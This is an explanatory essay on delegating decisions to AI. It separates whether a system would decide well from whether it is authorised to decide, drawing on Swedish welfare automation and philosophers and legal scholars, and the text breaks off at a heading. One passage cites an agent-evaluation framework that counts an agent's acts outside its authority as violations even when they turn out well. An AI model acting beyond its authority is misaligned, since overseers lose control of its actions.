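# Can an AI system decide well, and may it decide? Two questions in debates over delegating decisions to AI

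## The two questions and how they get confused

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving it the power to settle a matter, rather than asking it for advice. Tax offices let software issue tax assessments, social media companies let it take down posts, and carmakers let it decide when a car should brake. Debates about delegation usually involve two questions. The first, about performance, is whether the system would decide well. The second, about entitlement, is whether it may decide at all. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

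Suppose a city's benefits office buys a system that ranks claims for financial aid by how likely the claimant is to qualify. The office tests it on several thousand old claims whose correct outcome is now known, and it gets fewer of them wrong than the caseworkers did. The manager wants to let it grant every claim above a cutoff and refuse the rest. But the law gives the power to decide claims to the city's committees, which may pass it only to employees. The system isn't an employee, so it has no legal authority to refuse a claim, however accurate its ranking is.

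Something close to this happened in Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, residents there met a caseworker when they first applied for aid and then reapplied every month. If they reapplied online, a rule-based program compared their income and expenses with the previous month's and either decided or passed the case to a person. It handled about one reapplication in three. The city named the program Ernst and presented it as a digital co-worker, but the law let committees delegate only to employees, and everyone who ruled on it, apart from Trelleborg and its lawyers, held that this excluded software. Parliament then changed the law. The Swedish Government's *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), a bill on elections and decisions in local government, proposed letting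 municipalities delegate in some cases to an "automated decision function", provided that the ordinary law of administrative procedure applied in full and no other statute prevented it. The change took effect on 1 July 2022, according to the Swedish Government's *Key acts and ordinances entering into force*. It altered the legal answer without requiring the program to decide any better.

### What each question asks

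Recent work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone with little step-by-step instruction, treats authority as central to delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and adds that users of agents also hand over a good deal of authority over how the task is done. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that delegation requires assigning responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work and handing it out.

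It can be hard to tell whether a system is giving advice or making the decision. Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, only sends banks a score, and the bank decides on the loan. The European Court of Justice nonetheless held that the score is itself an automated decision where it largely determines the bank's refusal. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a survey of that country's law on automated administration, describes the ruling. By the same reasoning, an office that shows its caseworkers a ranking may have delegated the decision without anyone having chosen to, if the caseworkers follow the ranking every time.

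The capability question is whether the system would make this kind of decision well, by a stated standard and compared with a stated alternative. Ranking claims and refusing them are different kinds of decision, since a system can put claims in nearly perfect order and still turn away hundreds of eligible people because someone set the cutoff in the wrong place. The standard might be correctness under the entitlement rules or speed. Speed was Trelleborg's main reason for automating, and decisions that could take two days now took less than a minute. The alternative, or comparator, could be caseworkers alone or caseworkers using the ranking.

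The permissibility question is shorter: may the system, or the people who run it, make this decision at all?

The benefits office can pass through all four combinations of answers. At the start the system decides well and may not decide. If parliament amends the law, it decides well and may decide. Now let the rules on housing costs change while the system goes on applying the old ones. It starts refusing people who qualify, and it keeps its legal power to refuse them until someone takes that power away. A city that had run the same outdated system before the amendment would have had software that decided badly and had no business deciding anything. (Human officials decide badly with full legal authority fairly often, so there is nothing exotic about that combination.)

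Here, "may" means that the law allows it, which is only one of the things people mean when they ask whether a machine may decide. Legal permission varies from office to office. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that under Germany's general rule on administrative procedure, an authority can fully automate a decision only where a legal provision allows it and the official would have had no discretion. The parallel rule for social benefits is looser and permits automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official. In Sweden, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)* (2023) bars committees from delegating cases to any person or machine if they involve exercising public authority over individuals and either raise questions of principle or are otherwise of greater importance.

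Moral permission differs from legal permission, because a statute can allow what is wrong and forbid what is harmless. It is usually called legitimacy, the moral entitlement to hold a power over others. Legitimacy also differs from perceived legitimacy, which is the belief that someone has that entitlement. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) finds that writers on automated decisions keep confusing legitimacy with public acceptance and with accuracy.

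Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, show how easily the question of what people accept can replace the question of what AI may do. They clearly separate the two questions at the outset, saying that some tasks should arguably stay unautomated "for reasons beyond capability alone". To find out what AI should do, they then surveyed Americans about how much machine help they would prefer with each of 100 tasks, collecting roughly five answers per task in each of two versions of the survey. The average answer did not favour full automation for any task. This is useful to know, and Lubars and Tan are explicit that they mean to inform, not dictate. But people's preferences don't establish what is permissible, because most people may be comfortable with a practice that wrongs a few or dislike one that wrongs nobody.

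### Four mistakes

The most familiar mistake is to infer "may" from "can", for example by concluding that because a system ranks claims better than the caseworkers do, the office may let it refuse them. This assumes that whoever decides best is thereby entitled to decide. That premise is defensible but has to be stated, and public institutions don't generally follow it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American agencies know more about their fields than the legislature that created them or the courts that oversee them. That expertise is a reason to grant them powers, but they still hold only those that Congress delegates, under an "intelligible principle" to guide their use. On questions of major significance, Congress has to be extremely explicit.

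The opposite mistake is to conclude that AI should never be allowed to decide because it cannot yet decide well. If the software misreads irregular earnings, that is a reason to wait for better software, not to rule that no machine should ever decide a claim. Tomašev and colleagues come close to this mistake when they discuss fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions. They write that this "may not be something we ever choose to permit", because today's agents are so poor at such decisions. The word "may" keeps the sentence from being an outright mistake, but their reason only supports withholding permission for now. They would need a different reason to withhold it permanently.

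People also state a principle as though it were a worry about errors. A caseworker might believe that the office owes anyone in need a hearing with another person, but say at the staff meeting that the software gets too many cases wrong. If the error rate then halves, management will think it has answered her. The Swedish dispute could have gone this way. When the town of Kungsbacka introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. Lupita Svensson, a researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that a professional social worker has to assess each case individually. Inger Grahn, a union representative in Kungsbacka, said that there "aren't yet any algorithms" able to take individual cases into account well enough to follow the law. Taken literally, Svensson's claim would hold even if the software were flawless. Grahn's includes the word "yet", so a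 good enough program would refute it. Grahn may have meant exactly that. But if a social worker who held Svensson's view had put it in Grahn's words, the town could have answered her simply by improving the software.

The remaining mistake is to answer a complaint about authority with an accuracy figure. A claimant asks who gave the software the power to turn her down, and the office tells her the software is right 97 times in 100. The figure may be true, but it doesn't answer her question. Karin Enström and fellow members of the Moderate Party brought a complaint about authority to the Swedish parliament in the motion *med anledning av prop. 2021/22:125*. They asked that the elected municipal council decide whether to delegate to an automated function, and test results have no bearing on which body should make that choice.

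Some designers of AI agents now score the two questions separately. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores acts outside an agent's authority separately from how well the agent performs its task, so an unauthorised act that turns out well is still a violation and earns no credit. According to *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), discussion in supply chain research has moved from what automation can do to who should hold which authority.

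### The zero-error test

Many objections can be sorted by asking whether they would still apply if the system made no errors. Performance-based objections would disappear, and principle-based ones would remain. (Simon Friis and James Riley built a survey of Americans around the same contrast.) At the benefits office, "it misreads irregular earnings" would disappear, while "the committees may delegate only to employees" and "nobody there will hear me out" would remain. The legal scholar Karen Yeung made a similar point in a 2018 draft study for the Council of Europe. Profiling systems often predict people's behaviour very accurately, but the people they sort still have almost no chance in practice to take part in the decision or contest it.

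The answer identifies the type of objection, not whether the objection is a good one. Sheer prejudice against machines would survive the test, while a performance-based objection can be decisive, because the office has to choose among existing systems, which make errors. The test does determine what would count as a reply. Better software answers a performance-based objection, but a principle-based one requires an argument or, in the case of the committees, a statute.

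The result is sometimes unclear. An objector who can't imagine an error-free system may say "I'd still object" while thinking of the fallible software she knows. It helps to describe a concrete case, such as ten years of appeals that all confirmed the system's decisions, and to ask what evidence would change her mind. If she says nothing would, that is some evidence that she objects on principle, though she may simply not believe the case described.

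A deeper difficulty is that "no errors" presupposes a right answer. There is one when fixed rules determine how much money is due, but there may be none when the question is whether a family's circumstances justify extra help, and then it's hard to say what an error-free system would do. Svensson argues that putting the law on financial aid into code changes the nature of the aid, because the original text required social workers not to generalise. A program could apply the coded rules perfectly and still not meet that requirement.

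Germany's exclusion of discretionary decisions from automation raises the same problem. On one interpretation that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report, lawmakers wanted to limit automation to situations that computers could handle easily and that courts could fully review. Better computers would remove the first reason but might not affect the second. Yet the exclusion looks like a rule about reserved decisions, which a person must make however well a machine would make them.

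An objection can also mix the two questions, in which case the test should be applied to each part separately. Claimants want reasons for a refusal partly because reasons can expose mistakes, and an infallible system would make none. But Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that explanations also let people check whether a power is legitimate, for instance whether the decision rests on appropriate evidence. He suggests that browsing history shouldn't affect anyone's creditworthiness. Someone who agrees could still object even if browsing history predicted repayment perfectly.

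### Yeung's division of the worries

Others have already classified objections to algorithmic decisions. In 2016, John Danaher, writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, divided the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's objections into those about efficiency, which are ultimately about inaccuracy, and those about fairness. Yeung's chapter *Why worry about decision-making by machine?* (2019) gives a fuller classification, limited to fully automated systems, that separates worries about the process of deciding from worries about the outcomes. The left and middle columns below follow the chapter's headings in *Algorithmic Regulation*, edited by Yeung and Lodge, and the right column applies the zero-error test to them.

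| Worry | Yeung's group | Would it survive if the system made no errors? |
|---|---|---|
| No human able to take responsibility | Process | Yes |
| No participation, due process or contestation | Process | Largely |
| Unlawful or unfairly discriminatory inputs or algorithms | Process | Depends on the reason |
| Lack of transparency, explanation and reasons | Process | Partly |
| Dehumanised decision-making | Process | Yes |
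| Erroneous and inaccurate decisions | Outcome | No |
| Biased or discriminatory outputs | Outcome | Depends on the standard |
| Imitation of human traits and feelings | Outcome | Yes |

The groups match the two questions well at the extremes. Inaccuracy belongs to the capability question, while responsibility and dehumanisation belong to the permissibility question. In between, the match is weaker. Discriminatory inputs sit under process, but an objection to a system's use of postcodes is performance-based if the concern is that they lead it to misjudge people, and principle-based if the concern is that it is wrong to judge a person by postcode at all. Biased outputs sit under outcomes, and whether they count as errors depends on whether the standard includes fairness. A system can predict very accurately who will miss a payment and still spread refusals in a way that many would call unjust.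 The imitation of human traits is the clearest misfit. Yeung places it with the outcomes, yet the objector would be more troubled by a machine that passed flawlessly for a caring official than by a clumsy one.

Outside the two-way split, Yeung also worries about using such systems to predict what people will do and to personalise services for them. These worries cover population-wide surveillance and "hypernudging", the steering of people's choices through constant personalised prompts. More accurate prediction does not ease them, because it makes the steering more effective.

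None of the chapter's headings covers authorisation, the act by which a decision-maker receives a power, and the benefits office lacks authorisation. The omission makes sense because the chapter is about worries specific to machines, and this legal objection is not. It would have been the same if the committees had passed their claims to an outside consultant, who is also not an employee.

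## The case that good performance is enough for permission

The benefits office's lack of authority may look like a fault in the law rather than in the manager's plan. If the software would wrongly refuse fewer people than the caseworkers do, a law that reserves the decision for employees leaves some people without money the city owes them. Those people can fairly ask what they are getting in exchange. The city can point to the statute, but parliament still has to decide what the statute should say. Many people think it should assign the decision to whoever performs best.

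The strongest argument that good performance is enough for permission starts from the purpose of the power to decide. A city decides claims so that people in need get aid and other people don't. Caseworkers' interest in keeping that power can't outweigh a claimant's interest in a correct decision, just as surgeons have no right to operate by hand if a robot would kill fewer patients. Keeping the caseworkers is also a choice, and it harms people too, though they get less attention because nothing has changed.

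The legal scholar Aziz Huq recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Sunstein and Gaffe write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that preferring people to an algorithm that outperforms them "appears to be a serious mistake". They write "appears" because there may be a good reason to favour a human judge in a particular case. By "outperforms" they mean that the algorithm forecasts more accurately or better advances a specified goal, so somebody has to specify the goal before anyone can say who performs best.

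### From a lower loss to "should decide"

Suppose the benefits office has 10,000 claims to settle, and a wrongful denial causes 5 units of harm while a wrongful grant causes 1.

| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 300 | 200 | 300 × 5 + 200 × 1 = 1,700 |
| System | 150 | 250 | 150 × 5 + 250 × 1 = 1,000 |

The system performs clearly better than the caseworkers, and this result doesn't depend much on exactly how bad each kind of error is. If a wrongful denial is *w* times as bad as a wrongful grant, the system does better when 150*w* + 250 is less than 300*w* + 200, that is, when *w* is more than a third. Only someone who thought a wrongful grant more than three times as bad as a wrongful denial would prefer the caseworkers.

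Concluding from this comparison that the system should decide requires several assumptions, some of them empirical. Next year's claims must resemble those in the test, and the outcomes labeled "correct" in the test must be correct, not just what an earlier caseworker decided. The comparison must also include every serious option. If caseworkers who could see the system's ranking made 120 wrongful denials and 180 wrongful grants, their loss would be 780, and the system on its own would no longer be the best choice.

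The argument also assumes that someone has the right to decide what counts as a loss and to set the losses at 5 and 1. Adding up the losses assumes that it doesn't matter who bears them. The 150 people whom the system wrongly refuses need not be among the 300 whom the caseworkers would have refused. They could all be people whom the caseworkers would have paid, and most of them could be seasonal workers.

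The calculation also leaves out how the office treats people while deciding their claims. If losing the chance to speak to a caseworker harms each claimant by 0.07 units, about a seventieth of the harm from a wrongful denial, the total over 10,000 claims is 700 units, which eliminates the system's advantage. Anyone who thinks the office owes each claimant a hearing would refuse to assign a number to its loss at all. Defenders of the performance view therefore need an argument that claimants lose little or nothing of value when no person decides their case. Huq provides the most thorough one.

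### Huq's four grounds

Huq asks whether people have a right to a human decision, which the European Union's data protection law partly recognises. He considers only public bodies that use machine learning (programs that find patterns in past data) to give out benefits or impose burdens. People design, train and adjust every such program, so every machine decision already has some human involvement. The right would therefore add something only if it required human judgement after the program has classified someone. Huq considers four possible grounds for it.

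Accuracy is the most obvious consideration. American courts have said that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, exists partly to reduce mistakes. They ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and have avoided giving individuals a right to a correct outcome. Huq argues that machines usually do better than people by that standard. He cites a study of domestic violence cases that found machine-led release decisions could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%. He gives more weight to the worry that a program's errors may fall mainly on one race or sex. But human errors can follow the same pattern, and there may be more of them.

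People may also want to take part in the decision, for its own sake or because they have reasons to offer. Huq doubts that the wish to take part for its own sake supports a right to a human decision-maker. He thinks an impersonal machine may sometimes respect people's dignity better than a rushed official, and that the wish for a person's attention may fade as people get used to machines. He also argues from American law, where a defendant's right to counsel mostly protects her choice of a lawyer to speak for her, not her personal involvement. This legal argument is weak support, and Huq himself calls legal practice only a rough guide to moral value.

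Being able to offer reasons matters more, because people know things about their own cases that no database contains. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that a right to human review should be judged by all the errors that remain once everyone can use it, not by Taylor's case alone, and that reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as mistaken ones. When probation officers overrode a tool that predicted reoffending, the predictions became less accurate overall. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

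Huq also doubts that it would help to let only refused claimants appeal. Those who appeal may be the ones with money or education rather than the best case, and reviewers can't easily tell who is honest. Where the law makes only a fixed list of facts relevant, new information may not matter. If the program lacks a relevant fact, he would have the agency add it for everyone instead of correcting one file at a time.

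The whole argument depends heavily on this reply, and the evidence for it doesn't quite fit. A probation officer who overrides a score relies on her own judgement about what someone will do, whereas a reviewer handling a claimant's appeal may only have to read a payslip that the program never had. Studies of overrides don't measure how often that kind of review goes wrong. Huq is right that appeals have costs, some of which fall on other claimants. The benefits office would have to test whether appeals would reduce its errors.

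A separate objection concerns individualised treatment. Even when they can put their own case well, some people object to the program's method because they want the state to have reasons for what it does to them, and to judge them by their own conduct rather than by statistics about people like them. Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that designers build reasons into a program when they choose its goal and its data. Programs can take individual facts into account, and people generalise all the time, as they must to make any prediction.

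He does concede one difference. If the question is whether someone did something in the past, statistics about her group would point to her whether she did it or not, so punishing her on that basis gives nobody a reason to behave. But Huq thinks that deterrence is the state's interest and not hers, and that most official uses of machine learning are predictions anyway. (Someone punished on the strength of a group average might feel that she had an interest in the matter too.)

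The remaining concern is harm to society at large. If decisions cost less to make, the state may use its powers more often. Officials may trust software too readily, organisations with a lot of data may gain power over everyone else, and legal rules may stop developing. Huq sympathises with these worries, particularly the one about power, but he thinks an individual right is a poor remedy because it works only when scattered individuals choose to use it. He would rather audit the systems and break up concentrations of power.

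Huq tentatively proposes replacing a right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It should also comply with due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Taylor would be entitled to a better system but not to a human decision-maker. Huq would still keep machines away from decisions that have too little data, no measurable target, or an ethical element. He bases these limits on what machine learning can do rather than on moral principle, so better technology could in theory loosen them. However, he saw no reason to expect machines to handle ethical decisions in the foreseeable future.

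None of this shows that the system may decide, unless the only objection is that it isn't human. A claimant with no right to a human decision may still have a right to a decision by a body with the authority to make it. Huq says in a footnote that he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate, and so can't fully answer someone who thinks legitimacy requires citizens' personal participation. He is writing about how public bodies may use the power to decide that they already have.

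### What counts as a better decision

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese draws a broader principle from Huq's article. He argues that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If machines do better in the ways that matter, that is at least a prima facie case, which other considerations could outweigh, against a right to worse human decisions. Coglianese allows exceptions for one-off circumstances and for fundamental value choices. He expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, and he cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers as a sign of this. Customers who have needed the tool are more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute. But those customers could have shopped elsewhere, whereas a claimant in Trelleborg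 can't take her claim to another city because she dislikes how Trelleborg decides.

The case for a right to a better decision depends on what "better" includes. Coglianese agrees with Huq that a good system "folds in due process, privacy, and equality values". The right is hard to oppose on that definition, but error counts can't show which decision is better. People would first have to work out what due process requires, and it might require a decision-maker with lawful authority. If "better" means only fewer or less serious errors, the comparison is easy, but then someone has to show that nothing else matters.

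Others deny that good performance is enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions nobody can explain look arbitrary and so lose public recognition, even when they are correct. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that justifying the content of a decision leaves open whether the decision-maker had proper authority.

### When to hand over one's own decision

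Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out mathematically when delegation is worthwhile. A person, the principal, must either make a decision herself or leave it to an agent, such as an AI system. She is uncertain about the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options it has access to. The model assumes that both are ideally rational, so each assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the option with the highest expected value.

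Handing over every possible decision turns out to require a lot. Even if the agent shares all her values, the principal must trust its beliefs totally. Whenever she learns that it expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must come to expect that too:

E_principal[*X* | E_agent(*X*) ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every *X* and *t*.

If the person delegating and the agent may have different values, she must also end up sharing the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. So even if performance were all that mattered, a good record on some decisions wouldn't justify handing over all of them.

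Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. People pay financial advisers whose fees they resent, because the advice is worth more to them than the fee. When principal and agent would face the same mix of problems, Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating if

*L*(agent) ≤ *L*(principal),

where *L* is the expected loss, the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability and then added up. The principal measures the costs by her own values, so she can sensibly use an agent whose values differ from hers. The comparison of 1,000 with 1,700 at the benefits office has the same form.

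Better information isn't always enough. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one of the two values that aren't in the box, but he chooses according to his own payoff, which is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Over the twelve equally likely cases, his choices give Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, so she should keep the decision. (The published scores make Bob look worse than that because the sum leaves out two of his gains, but the verdict is the same.)

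Delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has greater reach, even if it is no wiser. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open three boxes, while Bob can open those and two more that never lose money. The extra boxes raise the average result per box from about 0.67 to 1.9. If the agent's greater reach brought it worse problems, the same reasoning would count against delegating, so the full version of the rule subtracts expected gains from expected losses and compares the two totals.

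In all these examples, Alice is entitled to delegate the decision, and only her payoffs count. At the benefits office, claimants have the most to lose, but their losses enter the calculation only as far as the office cares about them. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the principal may delegate, which Trelleborg's committees at first could not do.

### Raz and authority as a service

Huq, Coglianese, and Herrmann and colleagues all begin with someone who already has a power and ask how that person should use it. On their arguments, performance determines what is permitted only among the options that an earlier decision has left open. Performance still matters a good deal within that limit. If parliament lets a committee choose between caseworkers and software, a loss of 1,000 for the software against 1,700 for the caseworkers is a strong reason to choose the software.

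The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further and derives authority itself from a kind of performance. He asks in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities must serve the people they direct. Its central claim is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes from an earlier book of his. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably do better at what she already has reason to do by treating the first's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement.

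The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a doctor's diagnosis, which gives a patient a reason to believe something, from an authority's directive, which gives people a reason to act. The thesis connects the two, because on Raz's account being good at judging can give rise to a right to direct. For example, a taxpayer already has a reason to pay what she owes. If she would get closer to the right amount by paying the figure given by tax-assessment software than by doing her own sums, the assessment normally binds her, even if she never agreed to it. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz gives consent only a marginal role. It can make an authority legitimate when that authority only just fails his conditions.

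One of two further conditions, the dependence condition, requires an authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A program that set people's tax by predicting what they would pay without complaint would fail this condition, no matter how close its figures were to the right ones. Whether any software weighs reasons in Raz's sense is a separate question.

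The independence condition excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Raz bases it on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. Sunstein and Gaffe list naming children and finding a romantic partner among the tasks that people may think unsuitable for algorithms. Under Raz's condition, those people may be right, even if an algorithm would pick names that the children later liked better.

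So even Raz's theory contains an exception that no improvement in performance can remove. But the exception protects only people's choices about their own lives. No claimant ever had the right to decide her own claim for aid, so the exception gives her no reason to prefer a caseworker to a program.

Raz's thesis also compares following an authority with relying on one's own judgement, whereas the comparison at the benefits office is between caseworkers and software. Both might pass Raz's test, since both might apply the entitlement rules better than most claimants would. The thesis doesn't imply that the one with the lower loss should decide. That conclusion requires a further premise, that the best of the qualified candidates should decide.

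Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds this hard to reconcile with other parts of Raz's work. If this requirement is correct, an agency that kept its software's error rates secret might have no authority over the people it directed, even if those rates were very low.

Some philosophers doubt that performance can create political authority. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and David Estlund replies to such theories that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by A. John Simmons in which a state annexes part of another state and then secures justice and order there. Simmons expects people to feel that the annexing state still has no right to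 rule there. He aimed the example at theories that justify a state by the vital ends it achieves, but it counts equally against the view that whoever decides best should decide. Defenders of the theories he targeted reply that real annexations nearly always bring violence and injustice, and that this influences people's reactions to the example.

An example without an army avoids that reply. Suppose a company installs its program in the benefits office overnight, without asking anyone, and by morning the program has decided every waiting claim correctly. The manager would surely still object. Someone who thinks performance is enough could say she is really worried that a company that installs a good program uninvited may install a bad one next time. That is a fair answer, and it still bases permission on performance. But the relevant performance is now that of the whole arrangement for choosing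 decision-makers, not this program's error rate, and an arrangement that works well might require programs to have authorisation before they decide anything.

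## The case that some decisions must stay with people

The manager might stop objecting to the uninvited program once parliament and the committees had approved it. Others would still object, because they think certain decisions belong to people, however good the software is and whoever has approved it.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made a classic case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written Eliza, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. He thought of it mainly as a parody. According to the philosopher John Tasioulas's lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Weizenbaum's secretary asked him for privacy so she could keep confiding in it, and articles in medical journals looked forward to clinics using better versions on hundreds of patients at once. Weizenbaum came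 to think it pointless to predict what computers would one day be able to do, and cared more about which tasks people should keep from them. He wrote that "there are some human functions for which computers ought not to be substituted", whatever engineers get computers to do, and added that respect, understanding and love are not technical problems.

A sceptic can agree that love isn't a technical problem and still ask why only someone capable of love may refuse a person housing aid.

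### How a correct decision could wrong someone

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), offers an answer. She has in mind decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a high-stakes decision about another person in such a role owes that person recognition respect. This is the respect that people deserve simply for being human moral agents, an idea Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.
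2. Recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. That means endorsing it for this particular person, knowing what it will do to her life, and taking responsibility for it.
3. An AI system can't bear moral weight, and an official who merely reports its output doesn't bear it either.
4. So when a system makes the decision, nobody gives the person the respect she deserves.
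5. Withholding that respect wrongs her, whether or not the decision is correct.
6. A correct decision by a machine can therefore still wrong the person it concerns.

Philosophers have written about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. Susienka thinks something is missing even when nothing has gone wrong. If a court sends a man to prison for life, somebody should have faced what that means for him and decided to do it anyway. A clerk who reads out a computer's sentence hasn't done that, even if every judge in the country would have passed the same one.

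Most of the argument depends on premise 2. When a patient learns she won't get a transplant, her doctor may have studied the case and agreed with the refusal, or may only be passing on a system's decision. Most patients would probably mind the second more, but perhaps only because they wanted sympathy, which a kind nurse could offer after a machine had decided. Susienka needs the stronger claim that whoever decides must also feel the weight of the decision. That is easier to believe about punishment than about transplants, because a sentence condemns someone as well as locking him up, and condemnation has to come from somebody. Tasioulas similarly suggests that punishing a person treats him as responsible for what he did, and that full respect for him may require a judge who can take responsibility too.

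Susienka also complains that AI systems judge people by statistics about others like them, and she says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. This part of her argument is weaker, because a doctor's prognosis relies on the same kind of statistics, and Trelleborg's program used no such statistics, only the claimant's own figures.

A related argument concerns autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) doubt that a machine could exercise moral judgement, which is an objection about performance. They also argue that even if a machine could decide as well as a soldier, it still couldn't act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who fights because he wants to kill members of a group he hates, but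 who kills only legitimate targets. Sending him to war seems wrong, although he does nothing that a good soldier wouldn't do. Sending a sociopath who obeys the rules without caring about the reasons behind them also seems wrong. They consider a machine much like the sociopath because, in their view, it has no beliefs or desires.

The benefits office could have a similar caseworker, who refuses only people who don't qualify but enjoys it because she despises them. The manager would want her gone, but perhaps only because he expects her to start refusing people who do qualify. That is a worry about performance, and it may also explain the objection to the racist soldier.

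### Mercy, answerability and the right to a human decision

Tasioulas asks whether people have a human right to a human decision, using judges as his test case. He takes the case for AI judges seriously. Faster and cheaper AI judges might clear court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil. In the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that if expert lawyers found an AI's judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, the only objection to using it would be an irrational attachment to the familiar.

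Tasioulas replies that it also matters how a court reaches its decision. Litigants want reasons that justify the outcome in law, and a program can reach the right outcome for reasons that don't justify it. One image classifier, for example, told wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. Better technology could in principle supply proper reasons, but Tasioulas doubts it could supply answerability, because an AI system can't commit itself to upholding the law or take responsibility for a sentence, and its designers' responsibility is distant and diffuse. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know the judge might make more errors.

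He also thinks that an AI judge would lack solidarity with the defendant. A judge who shows mercy to a man with an abusive childhood may think that she could have ended up in his place. A program could pass the same lenient sentence, but without any fellow feeling.

These points apply more to sentencing than to much of the benefits office's work. A caseworker who checks whether someone's income is below a limit has no opportunity to show mercy. Some claimants would also rather not explain their finances to a stranger, which fits Huq's suggestion that an impersonal machine may respect people's dignity better than a rushed official. Tasioulas doesn't expect the right to cover every decision, and gives automated traffic lights as a likely exception. He thinks it matters most when a decision seriously affects someone and reasonable people could weigh the considerations differently.

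A right to a human decision could require an office to let people opt out of automation, to let them appeal to a person, or never to automate the decision, even for people who would prefer it. Susienka's argument from respect supports an opt-out better than a ban. If the office owes the claimant this respect, the claimant can presumably waive it, so a ban needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the individual wants. Susienka herself would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because human judges had been biased against them. (She cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but he argues against one.)

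### What happens to people who stop deciding

Susienka offers a possible reason. She thinks that handing decisions over also degrades the dignity of the people who do it, because they gradually lose the ability to make moral judgements and the habit of taking responsibility for their society. She borrows the term "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people feel shut out and stop believing that their contribution matters.

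If AI systems made these decisions, people would also lose the chance to notice that a rule is bad. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who repeatedly has to impose a harsh sentence may start to doubt the law, and juries have sometimes refused to convict people under laws they thought unjust. At the benefits office, a caseworker who had refused 40 families because of how the rules count a car might tell the committee that the rule was wrong, while a program would apply it perfectly without reporting a problem. The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, likewise fears that automating moral and political decisions would leave citizens less able to make them.

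This objection would hold even if the system made no errors, since people would then have even less reason to practise. But it is a prediction about how people will behave, and Susienka offers little evidence for it. The office could also catch the bad rule in other ways, such as by publishing how many families the rule excludes. And people could presumably stay in practice by making some of the important decisions rather than all of them. Tasioulas seems to accept this. He suggests that we may have a right to live in a society where humans make enough of the consequential decisions, and he would largely let each society choose which ones.

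### Which decisions to reserve

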